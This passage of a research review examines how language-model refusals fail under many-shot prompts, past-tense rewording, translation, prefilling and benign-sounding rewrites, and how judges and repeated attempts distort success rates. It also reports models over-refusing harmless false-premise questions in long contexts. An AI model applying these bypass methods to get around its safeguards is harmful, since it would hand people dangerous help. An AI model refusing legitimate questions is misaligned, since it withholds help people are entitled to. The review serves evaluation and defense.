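Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger α, so they needed fewer examples. This fits Wei and colleagues' doubt that scale alone would fix refusals. But the pattern may not hold for every task. For an older family of models, a formula in which size changed the floor but not the exponent fitted two of the ordinary tests well.

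### Why the examples add up

Anil and colleagues show how a power law could arise in a simple model. Transformers combine information from earlier tokens using attention weights, which add up to 1. Suppose one component divides its attention between the start of the text and n examples, and scores all the examples equally. For some constant c, the start gets a share of c / (n + c), and the examples together get n / (n + c). If c is 9, one example gets 10% of the attention, while 91 examples together get 91%.

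If the examples are identical, the remaining influence of the start shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, which gives an exponent of 1. If they vary, the variation in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which gives an exponent of 0.5. The researchers did not check whether real models work this way.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a different law. They treat the model as weighing up which kind of text it is reading. In the simplest version, the text comes either from an assistant that refuses or from one that complies, and each example shifts the odds:

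odds of compliance after n examples = starting odds × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more likely each example is if the assistant complies than if it refuses. Suppose the starting odds of compliance are one in a million and r is 2. After 20 examples, the odds are about even. If refusal training makes the starting odds another thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more examples, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Under the power law, the same training would instead multiply the number of examples needed.

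The shape of the curves does not show which law is right. Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial data, and when they fitted the laws to the whole curves, both had an error of about 0.028. When they fitted each law to only the first 5% of every curve, the Bayesian law predicted the rest better, with an average relative error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law.

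The two approaches lead to largely the same conclusion about what refusal training fails to do. Arora and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that alignment lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior but left the model just as able to learn it from examples. In experiments with artificial data, heavier training changed more than the starting probability, though larger models needed more training for this to happen.

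Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, gave two small open models the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples and recorded the request's activation. As the number of examples grew, the activation moved step by step from the region where harmful requests normally lie to the region of harmless ones. The translated requests in the Welsh example failed to trigger a refusal for a similar reason.

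Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. Their mathematical argument is weaker than their measurements. They define the activation after the examples as the activation that a small training step on those examples would produce, which assumes most of what they want to prove. They also average over the examples instead of adding them up, so the argument doesn't explain by itself why more examples have a larger effect.

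### Training against many-shot prompts

The power law shows whether a fix prevents the failure or only raises the number of examples needed to cause it. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely with few or no examples, but neither reduced the exponent α, which determines how quickly additional examples make a harmful answer more likely.

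They then trained on the attack itself. In the supervised version, the training prompts contained up to 10 examples, some of them harmful, and always ended with a good answer, while the test prompts had up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again, but α and K hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts, starting from an early version of Claude Instant, gave the same result. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed" the failure.

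A delay can still be useful. If a model's context window holds only 300 examples, raising the number needed from 100 to 400 stops the attack until the developer lengthens the window. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for some products but don't consider it a lasting solution, partly because the intercept also depends on features of the prompt that the attacker controls, such as its format.

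Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) report a better result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot prompts that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles that the model had to learn from examples. They also tested a filter that strips the special markers for user and assistant turns from a user's message, so an attacker has to make up substitutes.

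The table shows the share of acceptable answers, averaged over two judge models. The prompts had 48 shots, except in the third set, where they had 28.

| Test set | Original model | Filter only | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 78.5% | 100% | 96% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% |

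Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the made-up markers they put in half of their many-shot training prompts. Without the markers, they say, the training did not generalize beyond its own examples. They also suspect that the filter worked partly because such a small model could not interpret the unfamiliar markers, so the filter may protect larger models less.

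The two studies also tested different prompt lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 49 shots, or up to 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48. They never tested their model on more shots than the longest training prompts contained, so their flatter slope doesn't show that resistance extends to longer prompts.

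Their projection for the first set of harmful requests suggests that the repair may not last. The slope there was still downward, and they estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the window they used, but many current models accept far longer inputs. On the other three sets, the slope was flat or slightly upward, as it would be if the repair were lasting.

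The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned a new task from examples just as well. Its style was somewhat worse. In ordinary long conversations, judges preferred the original model's answers in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%.

### Adding text to the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt before it reaches the model. Anil and colleagues put a warning before and after a 205-shot prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that the text might be an attempt to mislead it. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%.

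The 2% is the best result in their paper, but they did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use. Adding it to every message might make a model refuse more harmless requests, a trade-off they left to future work. Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had introduced some protections and was still studying how prompt-based ones affected its models' usefulness.

Chen and colleagues' results help explain why the 20 refusals had so little effect. They added one example refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and varied its position. The attack success rate on HarmBench requests was 63.5% without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final question. Text close to the answer evidently has much more influence than text hundreds of examples earlier, and part of Anil and colleagues' warning was also at the end.

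The added refusal lowered the rate from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the models refused barely rose, from 9.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% for Qwen. Scores on general and long-document tests fell by less than one point.

The paper gives 63.5% for Llama both as its result at 32 shots and as its peak at 64, so it isn't clear exactly how many examples the attack needed. The repair, like an external filter, works only where the developer controls the prompt.

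### Whether length alone weakens refusals

Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so the original experiments could not fully separate the effect of more examples from that of a longer prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate them using Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The success rate depended mainly on prompt length rather than the number of examples.

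The content of the examples mattered little. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful ones did. Meaningless filler text also weakened them. In-context learning does not easily explain the effect of filler, which contains no answers to copy. The attack's success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window, rather than rising steadily as the power law would suggest.

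In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, every prompt also contained an instruction designed to make the model misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted, and their refusals weakened mainly near the maximum length. The main experiments therefore measured the effect of length on prompts that already encouraged misbehavior, whereas Anil and colleagues' standard prompts relied on the examples alone. Kim and colleagues also used only 50 requests and measured success rates instead of log-probabilities, so the curves in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

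Newer training may explain some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot prompts. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful examples weakened safety and harmless ones did not, as in-context learning predicts. In the aligned version, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Meta's training may have taught the model to resist harmful examples but not long prompts in general. It may also have made the model more willing to answer whatever follows a series of ordinary questions.

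### Newer models with long contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how long prompts affect refusals in more recent models. They gave models harmful tasks that required several steps with software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, mostly random tokens placed after the task. GPT-5 refused most of the harmful tasks however much padding they added, though they didn't test it on harmless tasks at the longest lengths. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, or to half its original level according to the results section.

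A refusal rate is hard to interpret without a measure of what the model can still do. Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test but was no more dangerous, because at 200,000 tokens it scored zero even on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution. GPT-4's answers in Hmong posed the same problem.

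Long prompts can also make models decline harmless questions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests questions that rest on a false assumption, where a good answer would correct the mistake. Claude Haiku declined none of them at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 78.8% by 512,000 tokens. Counting these refusals as successes would make the models look safer when they had become less useful.

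Earlier context may have little effect on refusals in ordinary use. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 cybersecurity tasks, some of which it should refuse. When the model kept the context from earlier phases of a task instead of starting afresh, its rate of correct refusals fell by 3.9 percentage points, and its total refusals fell from 44 to 41. With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

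None of these three studies filled the prompt with examples of compliance, so they don't show whether newer models still have the α that Anil and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues come closer to answering this, using two somewhat older models. The attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 at 256 shots without their repair. Both models were much more robust than Claude 2.0 appears to have been, but the attack still succeeded more often as the number of examples rose.

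### What a single short question can measure

A standard refusal benchmark sends each request by itself, so n is always zero. That gives one point on the curve, and no single point can determine a slope. (The simple power law is not even defined at zero shots. Anil and colleagues also fitted a modified version that starts from a finite value.)

The table of worked cases shows how much a benchmark can miss. If its percentages are treated as attack success rates, the models in the first and last columns (α = 0.5 and 0.1) would each give a harmful answer about once in 22,000 attempts, even with one example in the prompt. Each would almost certainly refuse all 500 requests in a benchmark of that size. At 256 shots, the first model would comply with more than half of the requests and the second with about one in 300.

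A larger set of single questions would not help, and a test with a few examples might not help much either. At five shots, the first model would comply with about six of the 500 requests, which a tester could easily attribute to judge errors. The benchmark could not detect a repair that doubled C, since the score was already perfect before the repair. To see the difference, testers have to send the same requests with several widely spaced example counts, up to the longest prompt the product accepts, and report the results for each count separately.

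## What refusal benchmarks leave out

Refusal benchmarks leave out prefilled, reworded, translated and many-shot requests, and some cover only a narrow range of short, direct questions in English. But the high failure rates on these unusual requests come partly from lenient judges and repeated attempts, so a fair comparison also has to correct for those.

### Near-copies and alarming words

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, looked for near-copies in AdvBench and HarmBench. They used a small language model to score the similarity of every pair of requests, with 1 as the maximum, and called a request unique if all its scores fell below a chosen threshold. For comparison, they took random samples of the same size from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

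More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of problems in a mathematics sample. HarmBench had far fewer near-copies. At 0.85, 16% of its requests had one, compared with 3.5% of the problems in its mathematics sample.

The mathematics problems are an imperfect comparison. They are usually several sentences long, with many names and numbers, while a benchmark request is often one sentence that opens with the same words as many others. This raises the benchmark requests' similarity scores even when their topics differ, although Golchin and Wetter chose a similarity model meant to limit the problem. The figures at 0.95 and 0.99 don't depend on the comparison with mathematics problems.

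Near-copies make a score look more precise than it is. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests were left. If a model treats all the requests in a group alike, the true margin of error on an AdvBench score is at least about 1.6 times what 520 separate requests would give (the square root of 520/207). StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench also reuse AdvBench requests (25 of StrongREJECT's 313 come from it), so similar scores on these benchmarks are not independent evidence.

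Golchin and Wetter also listed the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, including "without getting caught" and "commit identity theft". They argue that even unskilled criminals rarely incriminate themselves so openly, though they have no sample of real malicious requests to compare with the benchmarks.

If models refuse mainly because of such phrases, the benchmarks overstate how safe the models are. To test this, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the alarming language. They sent each version once to ten models. The table gives the average attack success rates.

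| Benchmark | Requests used | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Every model complied with at least 70% of the rewritten requests from each benchmark. On AdvBench, rewriting raised GPT-4o's compliance from 0% to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 2% to 83%. The researchers developed their rewriting method on AdvBench and HarmBench only, so the StrongREJECT result shows that it also works on requests it was not designed for. They turned reasoning off or set it low where they could, so these models might refuse more often with full reasoning.

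### Whether the rewritten requests keep the original harm

The rewriting changed the vocabulary and also moved some requests into fictional settings, such as a game world. Golchin and Wetter did not test the two changes separately, so the increase can't be attributed to alarming words alone. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, replacing one risky word in harmless prompts lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, a much smaller effect.

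A fictional setting can also remove some of the harm. Suppose a reader asks the library chatbot how an imaginary novel ends, and the plot is that of a real novel with the names changed. The chatbot reveals the real ending if it repeats it under the false names, but not if it makes up a plausible one. A judge may count both answers as compliance. Moving a request for a general method into fiction probably removes little of the harm, but a request to defame a real group no longer targets that group once an invented one replaces it.

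Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 score each answer twice, first for how harmful it was in light of the original request, and then for whether its details would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments. An answer had to pass both tests to count. On AdvBench, 88.16% of answers passed the first test and 87.54% passed both, so either nearly all the harmful answers were usable or the second test was too easy. GPT-5.1 had also written the requests, so if it mistook a rewritten request for one that kept the original aim, it could repeat the mistake when it scored the answer.

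Three experts checked 100 answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority vote on 90% of the harm ratings and 94% of the practicality ratings. These percentages are less impressive because most answers fell into the same category, and a judge that called every answer practical would also have agreed with the experts most of the time. Pairs of experts agreed with each other on practicality only 77% of the time, so the usefulness of the fictional answers is partly a matter of opinion.

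Even so, judging errors can't explain an increase this large. For the true success rate on the rewritten AdvBench requests to be as low as 3.86%, about 95% of the counted successes would have to be misjudged, and the expert check found a far lower error rate.

Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data labeling and would benefit if developers decided they needed better safety datasets. Their count of near-copies is easy to trust because anyone can repeat it on the public lists. Their view that developers' private safety tests share the same weakness is less certain, because they infer it from the models' failures and have not seen those tests.

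Other request sets make models look less safe than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of attacks. Models in that comparison had complied with 31% to 52% of the unmodified requests. Some of the requests were plainly harmless, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

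### How much depends on the judge

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's three judges differ by up to 23 points on how often the past-tense attack worked on GPT-4o.

| Judge | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1% | 88% | 87 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1% | 65% | 64 |
| Rule-based check | 13% | 73% | 60 |

The rule-based check overcounts compliance even on direct requests. It counted 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers to them as compliance, while each of the other judges counted 1%. GPT-4o's failure rate is high whichever judge is right. The choice of judge matters more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate of compliance with past-tense requests ranges from 25% to 61% depending on the judge.

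Judges can also misclassify one model's answers more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often marked a harmless kind of answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both its underlying model and its instructions, so identifying a judge requires naming both.

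*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. It tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, and people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.) Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was between 53% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

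The sample included only answers that had already triggered one judge, so it left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right and contained many false alarms and borderline cases. The same judges would presumably do much better on a complete set of answers than they did on this sample. The study did not test the GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B judges used for the past-tense attack, so it doesn't give error rates for them.

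Its finding about repeated attempts applies more widely, because a judge's false alarms accumulate. Suppose a model refuses every request and a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as compliance. If the mistakes are independent, the measured attack success rate is 1% with one attempt per request, 18% with 20 attempts and 69% with 115. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request fell from the highest reported success rate to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's compliance verdicts that people had confirmed.

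One recommendation is to collect several alarms for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each alarm has a 22% chance of being real and the chances are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of five alarms is real.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. When Struppek and colleagues sent Qwen3 32B each plain request 115 times, one judge found at least one harmful answer for 70.4% of the requests and the other for 92.2%. Requiring both judges to flag the same answer as harmful lowered the figure to 65.9%. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

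### Refusal phrases that hide harmful answers

Judges can also make attacks look less successful than they were. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studies safety classifiers, models trained to label answers as harmful or harmless. Companies use them as filters, and researchers use them as judges. One common training set, WildGuardMix, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled harmless. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of a safe answer, even though a model can apologize and then give the harmful information.

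Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of a classifier trained on WildGuardMix from harmful to harmless. Three unrelated sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%. More complete refusals changed more verdicts, from 4.6% for "I cannot" alone to 37.7% for a full sentence with an apology.

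Other classifiers were less affected. The rate was 6.0% for Qwen3Guard 8B, one of the two judges Struppek and colleagues used. Some of the reasoning models they tested wrote out harmful material and then refused, so Qwen3Guard may have missed a few of those cases. In Feng and colleagues' test, however, a refusal sentence at the end of the answer changed only about 4% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

Two classifiers trained on more varied examples of safe answers performed only slightly worse with refusal sentences than with unrelated ones, which suggests that the training data largely cause the problem. Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining. When they switched off a small share of each classifier's internal components, the average rate across seven classifiers fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary answers.

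General-purpose models used as judges have a similar weakness. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that apologetic wording sways them, so two tested models can seem to differ in safety when they differ only in how often they apologize. Close agreement with human raters doesn't rule out this bias, because most datasets that measure agreement don't control for apologetic wording.

### What repeated attempts add

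The formula for the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^K, assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. Published results show how far real models depart from this assumption.

One check uses the combined rates that Yong and colleagues reported for groups of four languages. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate for Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would be

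1 − (1 − 0.5308) × (1 − 0.4308) × (1 − 0.2885) × (1 − 0.1596) = 84.0%

The table compares this calculation with the actual results for all three groups of languages.

| Group of four languages | Highest single language | Combined, if independent | Combined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 53.1% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | 13.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 6.5% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

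If GPT-4 had complied with the same requests in every language, the combined rate would equal the highest single rate. The observed combined rates fall between that and the rate expected if success in each language were independent, and for the low-resource languages they are close to the independent rate. Some requests were harder to get answered whatever the language, but a request that failed in Zulu often succeeded in another language.

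The past-tense attempts on GPT-4o overlapped much more in which requests they succeeded on. The first attempt succeeded on 57% of the requests. If every attempt on every request had a 57% chance, two attempts would succeed on 82% of requests, three on 92%, and 20 on practically all of them. The actual rate after 20 was 88%, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that success often leveled off after about ten. All 20 rewordings failed for the other 12 of the 100 requests. Most of those 12 must have had a low chance of success each time, since 20 attempts with even a 10% chance each would all fail only 12% of the time.

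The past-tense attack on GPT-4o reached a 100% success rate on 50 AdvBench requests when each was attempted 100 times. Perhaps any request will succeed with enough attempts, but the last few successes could also be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of answers as compliant, it would count 63% of requests as successes after 100 attempts each, even if the model never complied.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that making a model's sampling more random can raise the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once over repeated attempts, even if the average attempt is no more likely to succeed. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models 49 times under each of many sampling settings. The share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls randomness, but the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the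 highest temperatures. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded.

The average success rate per attempt doesn't show how many requests will eventually get past a model's refusals if they are repeated. For two requests, the average is 20% whether each has a 20% chance per attempt or one has a 40% chance and the other has none. But 49 attempts at each would almost certainly succeed on both requests in the first case and on only one in the second.

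### Giving the baseline the same number of attempts

An attack that gets 20 attempts per request needs a baseline in which the unmodified request also gets 20. Otherwise, part of the measured effect comes from asking more often. In one test by Chouldechova and colleagues, repeating each of the 160 requests described above 50 times, unmodified and at a high temperature, succeeded on 83% of them. The best elaborate attack on the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, had a published rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges differed, and many of the requests were barely harmful, but the elaborate attacks evidently did little better than repeating the plain request.

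Struppek and colleagues gave their baseline the same 115 attempts per request as the attack. They also divided the plain answers into 23 groups of five, one for each prefilling strategy, and reported the best group, because they had picked the best strategy after seeing the results. These are their results for three models from one family:

| Model | Best five, plain | Best five, prefilled | Any of 115, plain | Any of 115, prefilled |
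|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 27.9% | 81.6% | 65.9% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 11.2% | 53.1% | 23.5% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, base model | 42.5% | 93.3% | 97.2% | 100.0% |

Prefilling has a large effect on the two aligned models with either five or 115 attempts. On the base model, 115 attempts without prefilling already succeed almost every time, so only the comparison with five attempts can show what prefilling adds.

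The past-tense study probably did not give its direct requests the same 20 attempts as the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion never state how many times they sent each direct request, but they describe the 1% baseline as the success rate of "a direct request". Twenty attempts would raise that baseline to 18% if every direct request to GPT-4o had a 1% chance of success, but would leave it at 1% if one request always succeeded and the other 99 never did. The baseline also rests on only 100 answers. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and at that rate 20 attempts could reach 64%.

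In single attempts, GPT-4o's refusals failed on 57% of past-tense requests and 1% of direct ones, which is strong evidence that repetition alone doesn't explain its failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no matched baseline, and the best substitute is the future-tense control, which also had 20 attempts. Claude's refusals failed on 5% of future-tense requests, compared with 53% of past-tense ones. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain Claude's failures, unless Claude refuses future-tense requests more readily than direct ones.

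### New inputs and longer searches

After these corrections, the evidence is strongest for translation, because people labeled the answers and the gap between Zulu and English appeared with one attempt each. The past-tense effect on GPT-4o is smaller than 88% but still large. If the Llama 3 70B judge rejected the same share of first-attempt successes as it did overall, the success rate for one attempt would be about 42%. The prefilling effect also holds against a matched baseline and under two judges. The many-shot power law doesn't depend on a judge, because Anil and colleagues fitted it to measured probabilities.

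The headline rates combine two effects that need separate measurement. One is a change of distribution, in which the tester sends the same requests in a new form, such as Zulu, and takes the average as in an ordinary benchmark. The other is a search for the worst case, in which the tester keeps trying forms of each request until one works:

average, over requests r, of Pr(at least one of K attempts on r succeeds)

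The result of a search depends on the number of attempts, K, and on how well the tester chooses each one. It is only a lower limit on the worst case, since a longer search might find more successful attempts. Golchin and Wetter's later results come from a search, because they kept rewriting the requests that had failed.

| Test | Original request | New form, one attempt | After a search |
|---|---|---|---|
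| Past tense, GPT-4o | 1% | 57% | 88% (20 attempts) |
| Translation, GPT-4 | 1% | 53% (Zulu) | 79% (four languages) |
| Rewritten AdvBench, ten models | 4% | 88% | 96% (three versions) |
| Rewritten HarmBench, ten models | 11% | 79% | 92% (five versions) |

In every row, most of the increase comes with the first attempt. A fixed list of reworded or translated requests, sent once each, would have exposed these failures without any search.

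The middle column still somewhat overstates how well the attacks work, because researchers tend to report the forms that worked. Zulu had the highest rate of the 12 languages that Yong and colleagues tried, and the average for their four low-resource languages was 35%. For someone who writes to GPT-4 in Guarani because it is their own language, the relevant figure is the 16% rate for Guarani, but an attacker with translation software can try all four languages and get harmful help with at least 79% of the requests.

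## Why the first safety evaluations did not test these inputs

Outside researchers were the first to publish most of these failures, months after companies had released the models, even though translating a list of harmful requests or putting it in the past tense takes no special skill. The documents that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic published between 2022 and 2024 show much of what the companies tested and sometimes why. They support some explanations for why the first evaluations left out these inputs much better than others.

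### What developers tested from 2022 to 2024

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They did not train it to refuse harmful requests, and left that to later versions. They first asked raters to mark whether answers were potentially harmful, but stopped because the raters had to guess how people would use the answers. The raters then marked specific features instead, such as violent content.

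Anthropic was already studying red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compares models of up to 52 billion parameters with different kinds of safety training. It measures an attack's success by the testers' own ratings and by the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation, so it considers the worst answers as well as average ones. It also calls for shared norms and technical standards for red teaming.

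OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a developer's report on a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI had recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and law, to red-team the model. Its staff also built automated tests for categories of banned content, including hate speech and advice on self-harm. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 responded to requests for banned content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 still complied. An 82% cut would turn a rate of 50% into 9%, and a rate of 5% into 0.9%.

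In a footnote to the system card, OpenAI said it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US point of view. It had some evidence that they carried over to other languages, but wrote that they "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance". The footnote appeared seven months before researchers published GPT-4's results in Zulu. OpenAI gave one example of a likely error, which was labeling text as hate speech when it would be harmless in another culture. It did not warn that GPT-4 might answer harmful requests in other languages.

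Meta gave a similar account of Llama 2 in July 2023. Its red teamers tried non-English prompts, which Meta called a well-known way to attack a model, but they looked for harmful output only in English.

Anthropic released Claude 2 in the same month. The company said its internal test used "a large representative set of harmful prompts", and that it scored the test automatically and regularly checked the results by hand (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to DailyAI, Anthropic said that Claude 2 was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless answers. If "representative" means typical of what people send, the set would contain few requests in Zulu and probably none that follow 200 invented dialogues.

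By March 2024, Anthropic was testing refusals on more varied text. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, its model card for Claude 3, reports refusal rates on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. WildChat includes ambiguous requests and conversations that switch language, but the card gives only one overall rate for toxic prompts and one for harmless prompts. A failure in one language could easily go unnoticed in these overall rates.

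Both companies tested their models' abilities on a much wider range of inputs than they reported for refusals.

| Input | Reported test of ability | Reported test of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | GPT-4: exam questions in 26 languages, including Welsh and Swahili | GPT-4: mostly English |
| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4: 3 to 25 examples on six of seven standard benchmarks | GPT-4: no results by number of examples |
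| Very long prompts | Claude 3: finding one sentence in up to 200,000 tokens | Claude 3: no results by length |
| Opening words for the answer | Claude 3: used in the same search task | Claude 3: no results with opening words |

In the search task in the last row, Anthropic added a phrase that introduced the answer and reported that this improved Claude 3's results "by reducing refusals". The task was harmless, and the refusals were presumably failures to answer a question about a document. But Anthropic had noticed that a few opening words can make a model less likely to refuse, which is how prefilling works.

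### How long each failure went unnoticed

The dates in the table are approximate. An input counts as possible from the date people could send it to a widely available model with refusal training. The last column gives the earliest known report by a developer.

| Input | Possible by | Failure published | Delay | Developer reports a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | July 2024 | 20 months | August 2025 (OpenAI) |
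| Low-resource languages | March 2023 (GPT-4) | October 2023 | 7 months | None confirmed; March 2023 for other multilingual tests (OpenAI) |
| Many-shot prompts | May 2023 (Claude with 100,000 tokens) | April 2024 | 11 months | April 2024 (Anthropic) |
| Prefilling | July 2023 (Llama 2) | December 2023 | 5 months | Uncertain |

Researchers took the longest to discover that refusals fail on requests reworded in the past tense, although this is the easiest of the four methods to try. It requires no translation, long prompt or special access to the model. Technical difficulty therefore can't explain the order in which researchers found these failures.

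When translation was first tested depends on what counts as a test. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that red teamers had got GPT-4 to write text favoring autocratic governments in several languages, and said it needed more tests to find out whether the choice of language changed the output. This was a multilingual safety test, but it did not measure a refusal rate, and OpenAI did not list the languages.

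Prefilling is the hardest of these inputs to assign a date to. In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt showed that merely telling GPT-4 to open with an agreeable phrase weakened its refusals. Vega and colleagues published a study of prefilling itself on open-weight models that December, five months after Llama 2's release. But people could already prefill smaller open models before Llama 2, so the delay may be longer.

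OpenAI had tried something close to prefilling even earlier. Its GPT-4 system card shows seven prompts that drew harmful answers from an early version of the model, though OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples by hand. One prompt contains a question and the first words of its answer, all inside the user's message. The early version continued the answer, while the released version refused. Unlike in true prefilling, the model could still start its own reply with a refusal, but the prompt shows that OpenAI's testers knew users might supply part of an answer.

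Researchers had also studied short versions of the many-shot attack, and predicted the general problem, before anyone measured it with hundreds of examples. Anil and colleagues credit two groups, one led by Rao and one by Zeming Wei, with studying the short versions in 2023. They also cite theoretical work from that year by Wolf and colleagues, which assumes that a model infers from its prompt what kind of text it is processing. If so, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behavior the model is capable of.

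Anil and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training was enough to stop the many-shot attack in short prompts. A developer who tested a prompt with five examples would have seen the model refuse and could reasonably have stopped testing, wrongly reassured.

### The expectation that refusal would generalize

These delays have several possible explanations. The developers stated some of them, others are inferences that fit the documents, and some have no real support.

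One explanation is that developers expected safe behavior to extend to inputs outside the training data. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, but Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code. They took this as a sign that alignment might extend to inputs that people had not directly supervised. They considered this important because supervising every task would be prohibitively expensive.

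They showed a few examples from hand-picked prompts but did not measure how far the behavior extended. They noted that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and called for more research on how well this generalization would hold as models became more capable.

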